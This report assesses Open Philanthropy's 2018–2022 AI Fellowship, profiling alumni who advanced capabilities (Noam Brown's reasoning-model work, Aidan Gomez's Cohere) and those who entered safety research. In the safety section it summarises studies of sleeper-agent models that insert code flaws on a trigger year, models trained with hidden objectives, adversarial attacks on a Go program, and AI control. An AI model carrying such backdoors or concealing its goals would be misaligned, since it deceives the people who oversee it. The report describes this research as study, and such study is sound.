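# Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship alumni who advanced AI capabilities: how a safety funder should count them

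## What the fellowship funded and what it asked of fellows

The Open Phil AI Fellowship was a scholarship programme for PhD students in machine learning. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran it from 2018 to 2022 and named 41 fellows in five yearly classes. It put the cost at about $8.7 million and filed the grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", its work on the risk of very capable AI systems causing large-scale harm.

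Some fellows went on to study the risks of advanced AI. Others built more capable AI. Noam Brown, from the first class, worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, and Aidan Gomez, from the second, co-founded the model developer Cohere. So Open Philanthropy, which worried about advanced AI, helped pay to train people who later worked on making AI more capable. Whether that counts against the fellowship depends partly on what Open Philanthropy wanted from it.

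In this report, *capabilities work* means research, engineering or company-building whose main effect is to make AI systems more capable, cheaper to build or faster to improve. Halving the cost of training a language model is one example. *Safety work* means research, policy or institution-building whose main aim is to reduce harm from AI systems, especially large-scale harm. One example is designing tests for whether a model deceives its users. A project can be both, because capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its aim.

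### The five classes

The names and figures below come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* grant pages from 2018 through 2022.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7: Aditi Raghunathan, Chris Maddison, Felix Berkenkamp, Jon Gauthier, Michael Janner, Noam Brown, Ruth Fong | over 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8: Aidan Gomez, Andrew Ilyas, Julius Adebayo, Lydia T. Liu, Max Simchowitz, Pratyusha Kalluri, Siddharth Karamcheti, Smitha Milli | over 175 | $2,325,000 |
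| 2020 | 10: Alex Tamkin, Clare Lyle, Cody Coleman, Dami Choi, Dan Hendrycks, Ethan Perez, Frances Ding, Leqi Liu, Peter Henderson, Stanislav Fort | over 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 5: Collin Burns, Jared Quincy Davis, Jesse Mu, Meena Jagadeesan, Tan Zhi-Xuan | 397 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11: Adam Gleave, Cassidy Laidlaw, Cynthia Chen, Daniel Kunin, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein, Lauro Langosco, Maksym Andriushchenko, Qian Huang, Usman Anwar, Zhijing Jin | not stated | $1,840,000 |
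| Total | 41 | | $8,710,000 |

The amounts are estimates of support over five years, because Open Philanthropy could not know future tuition fees or exchange rates. Some of them changed. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, recorded $1,135,000 for the first class in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), $110,000 less than the figure in the table.

The sources disagree about the 2021 class. Open Philanthropy wrote that about $1,000,000 would go to "four" researchers but profiled five, while Good Ventures recorded five people and $1,300,000. The two accounts would be consistent if one of the five gave up an award of about $300,000, but neither organisation explains the difference. In that case, the fellowship funded 40 people. The table includes all five because Open Philanthropy names them as fellows.

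In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, paid half the cost of five fellows: Chen, Jenner, Treutlein, Anwar and Jin. That helps explain why the 2022 class, the largest, cost the least per fellow, about $167,000 compared with $291,000 in 2019.

Over the first four rounds, Open Philanthropy accepted 30 people from more than 1,130 applications, fewer than 3 in 100, and in 2021 it accepted 5 from 397. Students selected this narrowly were probably already headed for notable careers.

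The funder also published a short profile of each fellow, and these profiles are good evidence that it knew about some fellows' capabilities work and interests when it chose them. Brown had already created Libratus, the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker. Maddison was a founding member of the AlphaGo project and held a research post at DeepMind. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019), Gomez was looking for ways to scale single neural networks towards trillions of parameters. Open Philanthropy described Coleman's research in 2020 as reducing the cost of producing state-of-the-art models, and a year later it said Davis was motivated by AI's potential to speed up technological progress.

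Some form of the word "align", the field's usual term for making AI systems pursue what people intend, occurs in 3 of the 30 profiles from 2018 to 2021 and in 7 of the 11 from 2022, the last class. The increase is only suggestive and may overstate any change in Open Philanthropy's own preferences, because the word was coming into fashion and four of those seven fellows also held Future of Life Institute grants.

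### Money, eligibility and mandate

The fellowship offered generous funding with few restrictions. In its October 2020 call for applications, Open Philanthropy offered a stipend of $40,000 a year, another $10,000 a year for research, and tuition and fees, from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD. Full-time PhD students in any country could apply, whatever their research topic within AI. The call appeared in UCSB GradPost, a news site for graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Rutgers GradFund's listing, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, gives the same figures for the stipend and research money.

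Five years of stipend and research money would come to $250,000 before tuition. The average fellow cost Open Philanthropy less, about $212,000 including tuition, because many were partway through their degrees when they joined. Gleave, for example, was in the fifth year of a doctorate at Berkeley.

Asya Bergal of Open Philanthropy advertised the final round on the Women in Machine Learning mailing list. The fellowship offered up to five years of support, with the possibility of renewal, and Bergal invited students who already had funding to apply if the mission and community appealed to them (Bergal 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). Those students could do a PhD without the fellowship, but it gave them a group of peers and perhaps more freedom in choosing a topic.

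Open Philanthropy listed four selection criteria for every class: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale impacts of AI a central focus of research. Only the last concerns risk, and it is broad. An "interest" is weaker than a plan, and the large-scale impacts of AI include good ones. Open Philanthropy said it thought AI would most likely bring significant improvements in human well-being, but that it also saw significant risks.

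Open Philanthropy gave fellows what it called a "broad mandate". It wanted them to think through which kinds of research were most valuable, form a community with like-minded students and professors, and finally "act in the way that they think is most likely to improve outcomes". Fellows were to judge for themselves what would improve outcomes. Open Philanthropy planned gatherings once or twice a year and hoped for a culture of "trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence".

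The public grant pages and calls for applications set no rules on fellows' later employment. They don't bar fellows from working at an AI company, require them to do safety work, or require them to repay the money if they do something else. Award letters could contain private conditions, though there is no sign of any in the public record.

The fellowship's loose terms were a choice, because stricter funding models existed. In 2018 Open Philanthropy also gave two other AI researchers about $159,000 in scholarships, with the stated purpose of growing the field of technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". It used no such language for the fellowship. The Future of Life Institute also offers PhD students a $40,000 stipend and a $10,000 research fund, but for research on AI existential safety.

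### What Open Philanthropy was trying to do

Daniel Dewey ran the funder's work on AI risk when the fellowship began, and investigated the grants for its first four classes. In a talk before the first call for applications, Dewey (2017) gave a more than 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, would arrive by 2036. Dewey thought good outcomes would be more likely if, by the time it arrived, capable people had spent years thinking about the risks, criticising each other's work and training students. The strategy was therefore "field building", which meant making the research fields around AI risk larger and better.

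PhD students suited this plan because they already had most of the technical skills. Until then, Open Philanthropy had supported students mainly through grants to their professors. Dewey expected a lot of the best ideas to come from students who encountered these problems early and had time to explore. He was "quite bullish" about paying them directly, but warned that the programme would be "experimental and iterative".

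A member of Dewey's own team later described the fellowship differently from that account, which makes it look like a way of producing alignment researchers. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user comparing several groups of young researchers had counted the fellows as "early-career AI safety researchers". Catherine, who gave no surname but worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme, replied that the fellows were mostly not "AI safety" researchers. She is almost certainly Catherine Olsson, whom the funder lists beside Dewey as an investigator for the 2020 class. She declined to set out the full case for the programme. The other user drew the natural conclusion that if the funder did not expect fellows to do safety research, its justification for paying them must be quite different.

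The two accounts can be reconciled. Open Philanthropy may have wanted to find strong machine-learning researchers, most of them outside safety, and put them in regular contact with each other and with the question of where AI was heading, so that some would switch to safety work and the rest would carry some concern for long-term consequences into whatever they did next. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, two of the funder's leaders, describe its early AI grants similarly in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They recall that the field was so young and the right interventions so unclear that the organisation built "talent pipelines" and gave grantees wide freedom. It ended up supporting many people who disagreed about what the risks were, and regarded this as a strength.

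This makes it hard to judge the programme by its own aims. If the aim was to produce safety researchers, every fellow who did something else is a miss. If Olsson's description is right, whether a fellow who joins a large AI laboratory is a miss depends on whether that person acts differently there from whoever would otherwise have held the job. The mandate is looser still, since someone who founds an AI company in the honest belief that the world will be better for it has done what the fellowship asked. Almost any career would pass that test, so passing it is weak evidence that the programme succeeded.

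Two firmer measures are available. One is to apply the selection criterion in hindsight and check whether the long-term, large-scale impacts of AI became central to a fellow's research. Dewey proposed the other, tracking how the fields grew, because nobody can rerun history to see which grants helped. Both measure only benefits, so a programme could do well on both and still have sped up the technology its funder was worried about.

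### The end of the programme

Open Philanthropy lists five fellowship grants, the last for the 2022 class. It does not seem to have said publicly why it stopped, though it did for another of its early-career programmes. Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship* gives a closing date in September 2023 and links to a note on the closure.

Staffing is one possible reason the fellowship closed. Dewey, a program officer, left Open Philanthropy before the last class and later received $175,000 from it for an alignment project. Around September 2023 Bergal, posting on the forum as abergal, wrote that Open Philanthropy had no open applications for object-level AI safety work, that one person was working full time on technical safety grants, and that many grantmakers there were "extremely capacity-constrained". A labour-intensive selection process could easily lapse in those conditions. But Bergal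 was describing technical safety funding in general, more than a year after the last class, and did not mention the fellowship. The closure is not evidence that the funder either regretted the capabilities careers or was content with them.

### Terms for counting a cost

No fellow broke a published rule by doing capabilities work, so anything counted against the programme has to be a *spillover harm*, meaning harm that a grant causes outside its aim. Here, that means people the grant supported speeding up AI. If a fellow's thesis let companies build a dangerous system a month sooner, the harm from losing that month of preparation would be a spillover harm.

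The definition assumes that speeding up AI does harm, but the funder was unsure. Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post in which Luke Muehlhauser, the funder's program director for AI governance and policy, treated the effect of broadly accelerating AI as an open question. Asked in 2017 about slowing AI down, Dewey said the funder had no good way to affect how fast AI developed. Dewey also questioned whether capabilities and safety were two separate technologies in a race, since much safety research needs fairly capable systems to work on.

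A harm also counts against the fellowship only if the grant caused it. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the grant. If a university would have paid a student's stipend anyway and the student would have written the same thesis, the fellowship gets neither credit nor blame for that thesis. This may be true of at least some of the last class, because Bergal's invitation included students with existing funding.

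*Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work at about the same time. If a rival laboratory was three months from finding a training method when a fellow found it, the fellow brought the method forward by three months at most. Replaceability concerns the fellow's effect on the field, which is separate from the counterfactual, the grant's effect on the fellow, so a grant could change a career completely and still barely alter the pace of AI.

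*Hits-based giving* is the practice of making many risky grants in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the rest. A funder might support 40 students and call the programme a success because two of them founded important safety organisations. A few grants can also do most of the harm. If one fellow made a major advance happen much sooner, that could outweigh the modest good done by dozens of others, and a simple tally of careers would not show it.

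## Fellows who went on to build more capable AI

Two fellows, Noam Brown and Aidan Gomez, have clearly built careers in AI capabilities. Brown helped create OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Gomez runs Cohere. Both had done important capabilities work before Open Philanthropy chose them. The public grant pages do not give the end date of each fellow's support, so the division in this timeline between work done during and after the fellowship is approximate.

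| | Noam Brown (2018 class) | Aidan Gomez (2019 class) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the award | Libratus, the poker program that beat top professionals in 2017 | The Transformer paper of 2017; research at Google Brain |
| During it | Pluribus, a second poker program (2019); research scientist at Facebook by June 2019 | Doctoral research at Oxford; co-founded Cohere in 2019 |
| After it | CICERO, a Diplomacy program, at Meta (2022); the reasoning model o1 at OpenAI (2024) | Chief executive of Cohere |
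| Late 2026 | Researcher on multi-agent systems at OpenAI | Chief executive of Cohere, which is raising up to C$7 billion |

### Noam Brown's work on games

According to Open Philanthropy, Brown developed algorithmic trading strategies and then studied the effects of algorithmic trading at the US Federal Reserve before starting a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University. He and his adviser, Tuomas Sandholm, worked on poker, which is hard for computers because players cannot see one another's cards. A good player sometimes has to bluff, and the best move depends on what the opponents believe.

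For a while, researchers tried to win at poker by building bigger programs. In *RL for LLMs* (2026), his slides for a Stanford course, Brown described a yearly contest between research labs that had become "a competition of scaling models". In 2015 the Carnegie Mellon team's program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four top professionals, with $120,000 in prize money. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, or about 7,280 in total. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

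Two years later the team succeeded with Libratus (Meta Research, *Q&A with 2019 Innovator Under 35 Noam Brown*, 2019), partly because the program did much of its computing during play. It started each hand from a strategy worked out in advance, then solved the rest of the hand afresh, in finer detail, in the later betting rounds. Brown's talk *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, from his PhD years, covers Modicum, a master-level poker program that used this method and needed only a four-core processor and 16 GB of memory to build.

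Brown later linked this work to reasoning models. At an Nvidia conference in March 2025, he said that people spend a long time thinking before they act in a tough situation, and that he had wondered whether AI would benefit from doing the same (TechCrunch, *OpenAI research lead Noam Brown thinks certain AI 'reasoning' models could've arrived*, 2025).

Open Philanthropy announced Brown's fellowship in May 2018. By June 2019 he was a research scientist at Facebook, now Meta, and that year he and Sandholm presented Pluribus, which beat elite poker professionals. Brown was already well into his PhD when he won the fellowship, so he probably received much less than five years of support.

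At Meta, Brown and his teammates developed CICERO, the first AI to reach human-level performance in Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate in private messages and then all move at once. To play well, a program has to plan, persuade other players and predict which promises they will keep. CICERO therefore combined planning methods from Brown's earlier game-playing work with a language model, the kind of system he later worked with at OpenAI.

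### How computing for longer improves an answer

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and does roughly the same amount of computing for each. If it has to answer immediately, it does little more computing for a hard question than for an easy one.

Writing out the working avoids this problem. Suppose a model is asked for 47 × 36. Instead of having to get the answer right in one go, it might write 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 1,692. Each step is easy, and the model can build on earlier steps because it takes its own earlier text as input.

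Longer working also creates more chances for mistakes, so developers train the model on many problems with answers that a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and developers adjust it so that the kinds of working that led to correct answers become more likely. This is *reinforcement learning*, or learning from trial and error. Over many rounds, the model gets better at splitting a problem into cases, checking a step and abandoning a failing approach.

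After that training, a developer can improve the answers by letting the model write for longer. In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown said that models do better on basically any reasoning benchmark the longer they think. He compared it to taking an American college entrance exam in five minutes versus five hours.

This gave developers a new way to spend money on better AI. In his Stanford slides, Brown pointed out that the cost of training models had grown rapidly while the cost of using them stayed low. A ChatGPT answer without reasoning cost less than a cent. If a difficult question was worth several dollars to somebody, developers could spend much more on answering it.

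Time is the limit, because nobody wants to wait three years for a response, as Brown told Patel. The next step is therefore to run many copies of a model at once. Suppose each copy has an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, and correct answers can be reliably recognised. Ten copies would then solve it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real gains are usually smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and many answers are hard to check.

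Copies can also divide the work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a system of 10,000 AI agents. The agents produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or about 41 tokens a second each. A single agent working at that speed would have needed about a century. Brown said that working in parallel is less efficient than one long line of thought, because no single agent has all the context. He added that researchers don't yet have very good science on how such systems behave at this scale.

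### Brown's part in reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Patel called Brown "one of the foundational contributors" to it. According to Latent Space's podcast page *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he shares credit in the launch video and in the system card, the document OpenAI published on the model's abilities and risks. TechCrunch reported that by March 2025 he was leading OpenAI's research on AI reasoning.

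These descriptions show that Brown was important to o1, but they don't separate his contribution from his colleagues'. The best evidence for that is an interview he and a colleague, Hunter Lightman, gave to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Brown said that o1 took years of research, much of which failed, and that OpenAI's leaders kept investing in it despite early setbacks. Lightman said he had not had as much conviction as Brown from the very beginning, so Brown seems to have believed in the approach earlier than at least one colleague who worked on it. Early conviction can matter a great deal when a project keeps failing, but OpenAI's leaders had it too.

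Brown has also said that certain kinds of reasoning model could have arrived 20 years earlier if researchers had known the right approach. If so, good ideas were scarce, which would make the people who had them more valuable. But he was judging in hindsight, and DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released their own reasoning models shortly after o1.

o1 is clearly capabilities work, but it may also have helped safety. A model that writes out its working gives people something to read when they want to know how it reached an answer. But Patel headed one part of his interview "Chain of thought is degrading", so that benefit may not last. Patel also credited Brown with being among the first to see that reasoning models could preview the future. If developers spend a lot of computing on one answer today, they can see roughly what models will be able to do a few years later, and a funder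 worried about advanced AI would want that kind of warning.

In late 2026 Brown was still at OpenAI, working on systems of many agents. That November, Radar Digital reported in *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* that he advised promising students to join AI labs before finishing their degrees. He said that people hired this way had performed exceptionally well. His advice is nearly the opposite of Dewey's case for funding PhD students.

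### Aidan Gomez and Cohere

Gomez co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* with seven others before he applied for the fellowship. The 2017 paper introduced the *Transformer*, the design behind almost all of today's large language models. Earlier language networks mostly had to process text one word at a time. A Transformer calculates how relevant each word is to every other word, and during training it can do this for the whole text at once. That let developers spread training over many chips and use far more text.

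When the award came in May 2019, Gomez was a doctoral student at Oxford and a student researcher at Google Brain, an AI laboratory. He had previously worked there with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and he led FOR.ai, a research group that offered mentorship and encouraged academia and industry to work together. The trillions of parameters that Open Philanthropy mentioned in his profile were then a distant goal. Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI had announced that February, had 1.5 billion of them, so a network with a trillion would have been more than 600 times larger.

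Gomez founded Cohere with Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst in the same year as the award, but it is unclear which came first. *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西, dates the company to 2019 without giving a month. Open Philanthropy's May 2019 profile mentions FOR.ai and Google Brain but not Cohere. That would fit a founding later in the year, although a short profile could easily have left out a company that was just starting.

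Cohere sells language models, search tools and AI agents to businesses and governments, which can run them on their own computers. A bank, for example, can use a model without sending its documents to an outside company. Cohere's main family of language models is called Command. In May 2026 it released Command A+ as an open model, and a compressed version runs on two Nvidia H100 chips. North, Cohere's agent platform, connects to a company's files and office software so that employees can set up agents in ordinary language. A new version in October added memory between sessions and shared knowledge libraries.

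The company raised about C$380 million in 2023, C$700 million in 2024 and C$840 million in 2025, according to 智东西. On 29 October 2026 it announced the first part of a funding round that could reach C$7 billion (about US$5 billion), which it called the largest private financing ever by a Canadian technology company. Dina's *'Frontier fatalism'* (2026), a report in The Next Web, names the retailer Schwarz Group as the lead investor and Nvidia among the others. The Canadian government agreed to put in up to US$1.14 billion.

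If Cohere raises the full amount, the deal will value it at C$35.7 billion, about 3.6 times its value a year earlier. Cohere had 300 customers, 20 times as many as the year before, and its recurring revenue had grown by more than 165%. In September, it signed an agreement to merge with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval. The combined company would have more than 1,000 employees.

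Only some of Cohere's work makes AI more capable. Helping a bank search its documents spreads existing AI but does little to improve it. Training a new frontier model, which Cohere plans to do with its new funding, is capabilities work, and so is releasing an open model that other developers can build on. In October, Cohere proposed buying AISLE, whose autonomous systems find and repair unknown flaws in important software. These systems could protect hospitals and power companies from attack, but they would also require AI that is very good at finding flaws.

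Cohere's size does not show whether it has made AI advance faster. A company can be worth billions while its models trail the most advanced ones, in which case it speeds up the use of AI more than the invention of better AI. When the funding round was announced, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the most powerful AI systems were concentrated in "a very small number of companies" in very few countries. Gomez also presents Cohere as an alternative to the dominant laboratories.

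### What Gomez has said about AI risk

In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay Cohere published on 13 September 2026, Gomez argued that AI carries serious risks and needs guardrails, and that the largest companies should not decide how to handle those risks. He began by describing failures in banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, and cyberattacks that get cheaper faster than defences improve.

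Gomez mostly criticized the big laboratories, which he accused of using fear to win an exemption from competition rules. He called the arrangement a cartel and compared it to the market for credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved three firms to rate bonds and, he wrote, never published criteria for other firms to qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later still only three firms were approved, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities that helped cause the financial crisis. Gomez expects AI safety standards to fail in the same way if a few companies write them.

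He repeated the argument that week. The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) quotes him saying a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe. Kervin's *AI companies need to show their work* (2026) reports that he challenged doomsday predictions at ALL IN, a Canadian AI conference.

Gomez disputes the more catastrophic forecasts but accepts that AI can do large-scale damage. His argument about cartels is about who should make the rules, and could be correct whether or not a catastrophe is likely. Cohere also competes with the companies he was criticising. He made these statements seven years after the award, so they don't show what he believed as a student. In 2019 Open Philanthropy described him as taking "a humanist stance on machine learning applications and their risks", which fits his 2026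 views but would fit many others too.

### Other fellows' work in laboratories and on infrastructure

When they won their awards, several other fellows were doing research that could make AI more capable or cheaper to build. Cody Coleman's work at Stanford fits the definition of capabilities work most closely. He worked on DAWNBench and MLPerf, benchmarks that compare how fast different hardware and software can train and run models. He also studied how to train models with less data. In *active learning*, a program chooses the examples most worth paying a person to label. In *core-set selection*, it looks for a small part of a dataset that will train a model almost as well as the whole. Open Philanthropy described the purpose as "democratizing machine learning". Cheaper training lets more people build good models, but it also lets the richest laboratories get more from the same budget.

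Jared Quincy Davis, another Stanford student, wanted to apply the methods behind AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, to messier real-world problems. He worked on the computing and memory limits of using neural networks to represent complex systems in fine detail. Open Philanthropy listed uses for his research in structural biology, industrial control, robot planning and language processing. A method that works in so many areas can speed up AI well beyond the project it was designed for.

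Chris Maddison was already at DeepMind when he won his award. By 2020 he was helping to supervise Dami Choi, a University of Toronto student who became a fellow that year. Choi had already spent a year at Google working on speeding up training, and wanted to make neural network training faster, more reliable and more interpretable. Faster training is a capabilities goal, while reliability and interpretability also matter for safety.

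The research of Clare Lyle and Stanislav Fort is harder to label. Lyle, at Oxford, studied *generalisation*, or how well a model handles data it did not see in training. After a year in a research residency at Google, Fort tried to develop a scientific understanding of deep learning at Stanford, where he also applied machine learning to physics. A better theory of neural networks could help people both build stronger models and predict when a model will fail.

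Open Philanthropy chose Michael Janner and Siddharth Karamcheti before they had started their PhDs. Janner's goal was to advance capabilities. He wanted machines to solve problems as flexibly as people do, using *compositional representations*, which are building blocks that a system can recombine to deal with something new. Karamcheti, who was finishing a year at Facebook's AI laboratory, was interested in both capabilities and safety. He wanted to build agents that could understand language, work with people and "act safely in different environments".

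These descriptions cover what the eight fellows were studying or had done by the time of their awards. They don't include where the fellows worked afterwards, so they are not enough to determine whether any of the eight belongs in the same group as Brown and Gomez.

### What Open Philanthropy could see when it made the awards

Brown's later direction was partly visible in his 2018 profile, which described AI systems "capable of strategic reasoning" in situations with several participants and hidden information. The description still fit his work in 2026, which was on reasoning and systems of many agents. But nobody could have predicted from it that his work would come to involve language models. OpenAI published its first GPT model the month after Brown's award, and that model could not reason at anything like the level of o1.

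Gomez's direction was easier to predict. He was already trying to make networks much larger, and he had helped invent the design that made this practical. A reader of his profile could reasonably have expected him to build large models, though perhaps not at his own company.

Of the 30 fellows' profiles from 2018 to 2021, eight mention past or current work at Google, DeepMind, Facebook or OpenAI (Maddison, Jon Gauthier, Gomez, Karamcheti, Alex Tamkin, Choi, Ethan Perez and Fort). Brown's profile does not, so a funder that had screened out students with experience at these labs would have rejected Gomez and kept Brown.

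The research descriptions could be ambiguous too. Perez wanted to develop algorithms that could eventually "answer questions that people cannot". That sounds like a plan for more powerful AI, but it also describes a central problem in safety research, which is how to train a system when nobody can check its answers.

Of the ten fellows discussed before Perez, only Gomez, Karamcheti and Choi had profiles that mentioned risk, safety or reliability. The other seven may still have cared about these things, since applicants presumably told Open Philanthropy more about their interests than its one-paragraph profiles included.

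## Fellows who went into safety, and a count of all 41

Ethan Perez went into safety, though his profile could have described either safety or capabilities research. 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez* reports that he wrote his thesis at New York University on fixing undesirable behaviour in language models and joined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2022. In mid-2026 he was leading a team there, according to *Ethan Perez*, a page from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The team works on making models harder to trick and on *AI control*, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm.

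One of Ethan Perez's best-known results concerns *sleeper agents*, models that behave well until they meet a trigger. He and his colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time. On his research forum profile, *Ethan Perez*, he also lists automated red teaming, in which one language model searches for prompts that make another misbehave.

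### Other careers in safety

Dan Hendrycks, from the same 2020 class as Perez, is executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. In May 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. That year Hendrycks became safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, for a salary of $1 and no equity. He still held the post in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor page from a Singapore conference on AI.

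Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. When he won his award in 2022, he had already shown that an AI player can make its opponent fail by behaving in ways that look random. Open Philanthropy noted that he was testing whether programs better than any human at a narrow task had the same weakness. He and his colleagues found it in KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by training an attacker that beat it in more than 97% of games, even though the attacker played Go poorly by ordinary standards.

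Gleave has since worked on safeguards for language models. His FAR.AI author page, *Adam Gleave*, lists a July 2025 toolkit that measures how much more dangerous an open model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. Without safeguards, larger models had more dangerous capabilities than smaller ones.

Collin Burns, from the 2021 class, studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can test this directly yet, so in 2023 Burns and his colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model in place of people. They trained a much stronger model on the weak model's labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model outperformed that model and came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The result is encouraging, but GPT-4 still fell short of its full ability, and that gap would matter a great deal if people were the weak supervisors.

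Aditi Raghunathan, from the first class, later joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University. She works on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. An attacker might change a photograph of a cat so little that a person sees no difference, yet the model labels it a truck. In 2019 she and her colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to an image classifier's training data, and its accuracy under attack rose to more than five percentage points above the previous best.

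The last class has several safety researchers. In 2024 Erik Jenner and his colleagues found that a chess-playing neural network represented moves it might make later in the game. They could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal signals, with 92% accuracy in the positions they studied. This was early evidence that a network can learn to plan without anyone programming it to, which matters to anyone worried about AI systems that scheme. By 2025 Jenner was publishing safety research at Google DeepMind.

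Johannes Treutlein worked on a related problem at Anthropic. In 2025 he and his colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not inspect its weights or training data, failed.

Zhijing Jin is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists a 2025 paper from her group on games in which players gain as a group by contributing to a shared pot. Models trained to reason at length tended to let the other players contribute. The institute also credits two of her classmates, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, with co-writing a 2023 survey of the limits of training AI on human feedback.

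### How safety researchers' work can help capabilities

Hendrycks also helped create two of the test sets that AI companies have used most. In 2020 he, Burns and five colleagues introduced MMLU, nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In 2021 he, Burns and others introduced MATH, 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions. Hendrycks was a fellow when he worked on both, and Burns became one soon afterwards.

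The two benchmarks had different purposes. MMLU was meant to be broad enough to expose what language models did not know. The MMLU paper reported that models often failed to recognise when they were wrong, and that some did little better than guessing on law and morality, which it called socially important. A safety researcher could reasonably want the public to know about these weaknesses.

The MATH paper aimed more directly at improving capabilities. It found that making models bigger was doing little to improve their mathematics, and said that researchers would probably need better algorithms. It also came with a large collection of practice material to help other people raise their models' scores. The best model tested solved about 7% of the problems.

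AI labs then used the tests for years. The largest GPT-3 model scored about 44% on MMLU when the test came out, and OpenAI reported 86% for GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, the reasoning model Noam Brown worked on, solved about 95% of a sample of MATH problems.

A test can speed up AI by helping developers choose what to build. Suppose a company trains one model on web pages and another on the same pages plus textbooks. If the second scores three points higher on MMLU, the company has a reason to buy more textbooks. Without a good test, it might notice the difference much later or keep the worse method.

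MATH also supplied training material. Each problem has a final answer that a computer can check, which suits the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. In 2023 Hunter Lightman, later Brown's colleague on o1, and others at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in a model's solutions to MATH problems, and used them to train a second model to spot bad steps. They solved 78% of a set of test problems by generating many solutions to each and keeping the one the second model rated highest.

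So one fellow's test set, MATH, helped OpenAI, where another fellow was about to work on reasoning. It is harder to say how much it helped, because OpenAI could have made its own. Seven months after MATH appeared, OpenAI released a set of 8,500 easier mathematics problems. Without MATH, researchers might have lost some months, but they would soon have had other mathematics tests.

The tests also have a real safety benefit, because governments and safety researchers cannot prepare for what AI can do if nobody measures it. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hendrycks pointed out that AI systems went from barely doing arithmetic to silver-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2024, and that their capabilities and risks "can change very quickly". This is a good argument for measuring progress, although he made it years after building the tests. It isn't a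 reason for the practice material, which was there to raise scores.

In *Research Projects*, Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, now rules out work that makes AI safer only by making it more capable in general. This rule might allow a new test of general knowledge, since a test measures a model without changing it, but a large set of practice problems for raising the score would be hard to defend.

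Contributions that fellows made before their awards should not count for or against the fellowship. The World Economic Forum's *Dan Hendrycks* credits Hendrycks with GELU, a formula that determines how strongly each unit in a neural network passes on its signal. Nearly all leading models came to use it, including GPT-3, but he published it in 2016, four years before his award.

Perez's work is similarly mixed. Around the time of his award in 2020, he helped develop *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a language model looks up relevant documents before it answers. A company can use it to make a chatbot answer from the company's manuals. This reduces some errors but mostly makes the system more useful, and the technique has spread far beyond safety research.

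### Rules for counting the fellows

In the main count, each fellow's category depends on what they have mostly worked on since the award. A fellow counts under safety or capabilities if that work mainly fits the earlier definition of either one, under mixed if it fits both about equally, and under other research if it fits neither. Work on reliability, fairness and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) counts as safety here, because it is usually meant to stop AI systems from failing or treating people badly.

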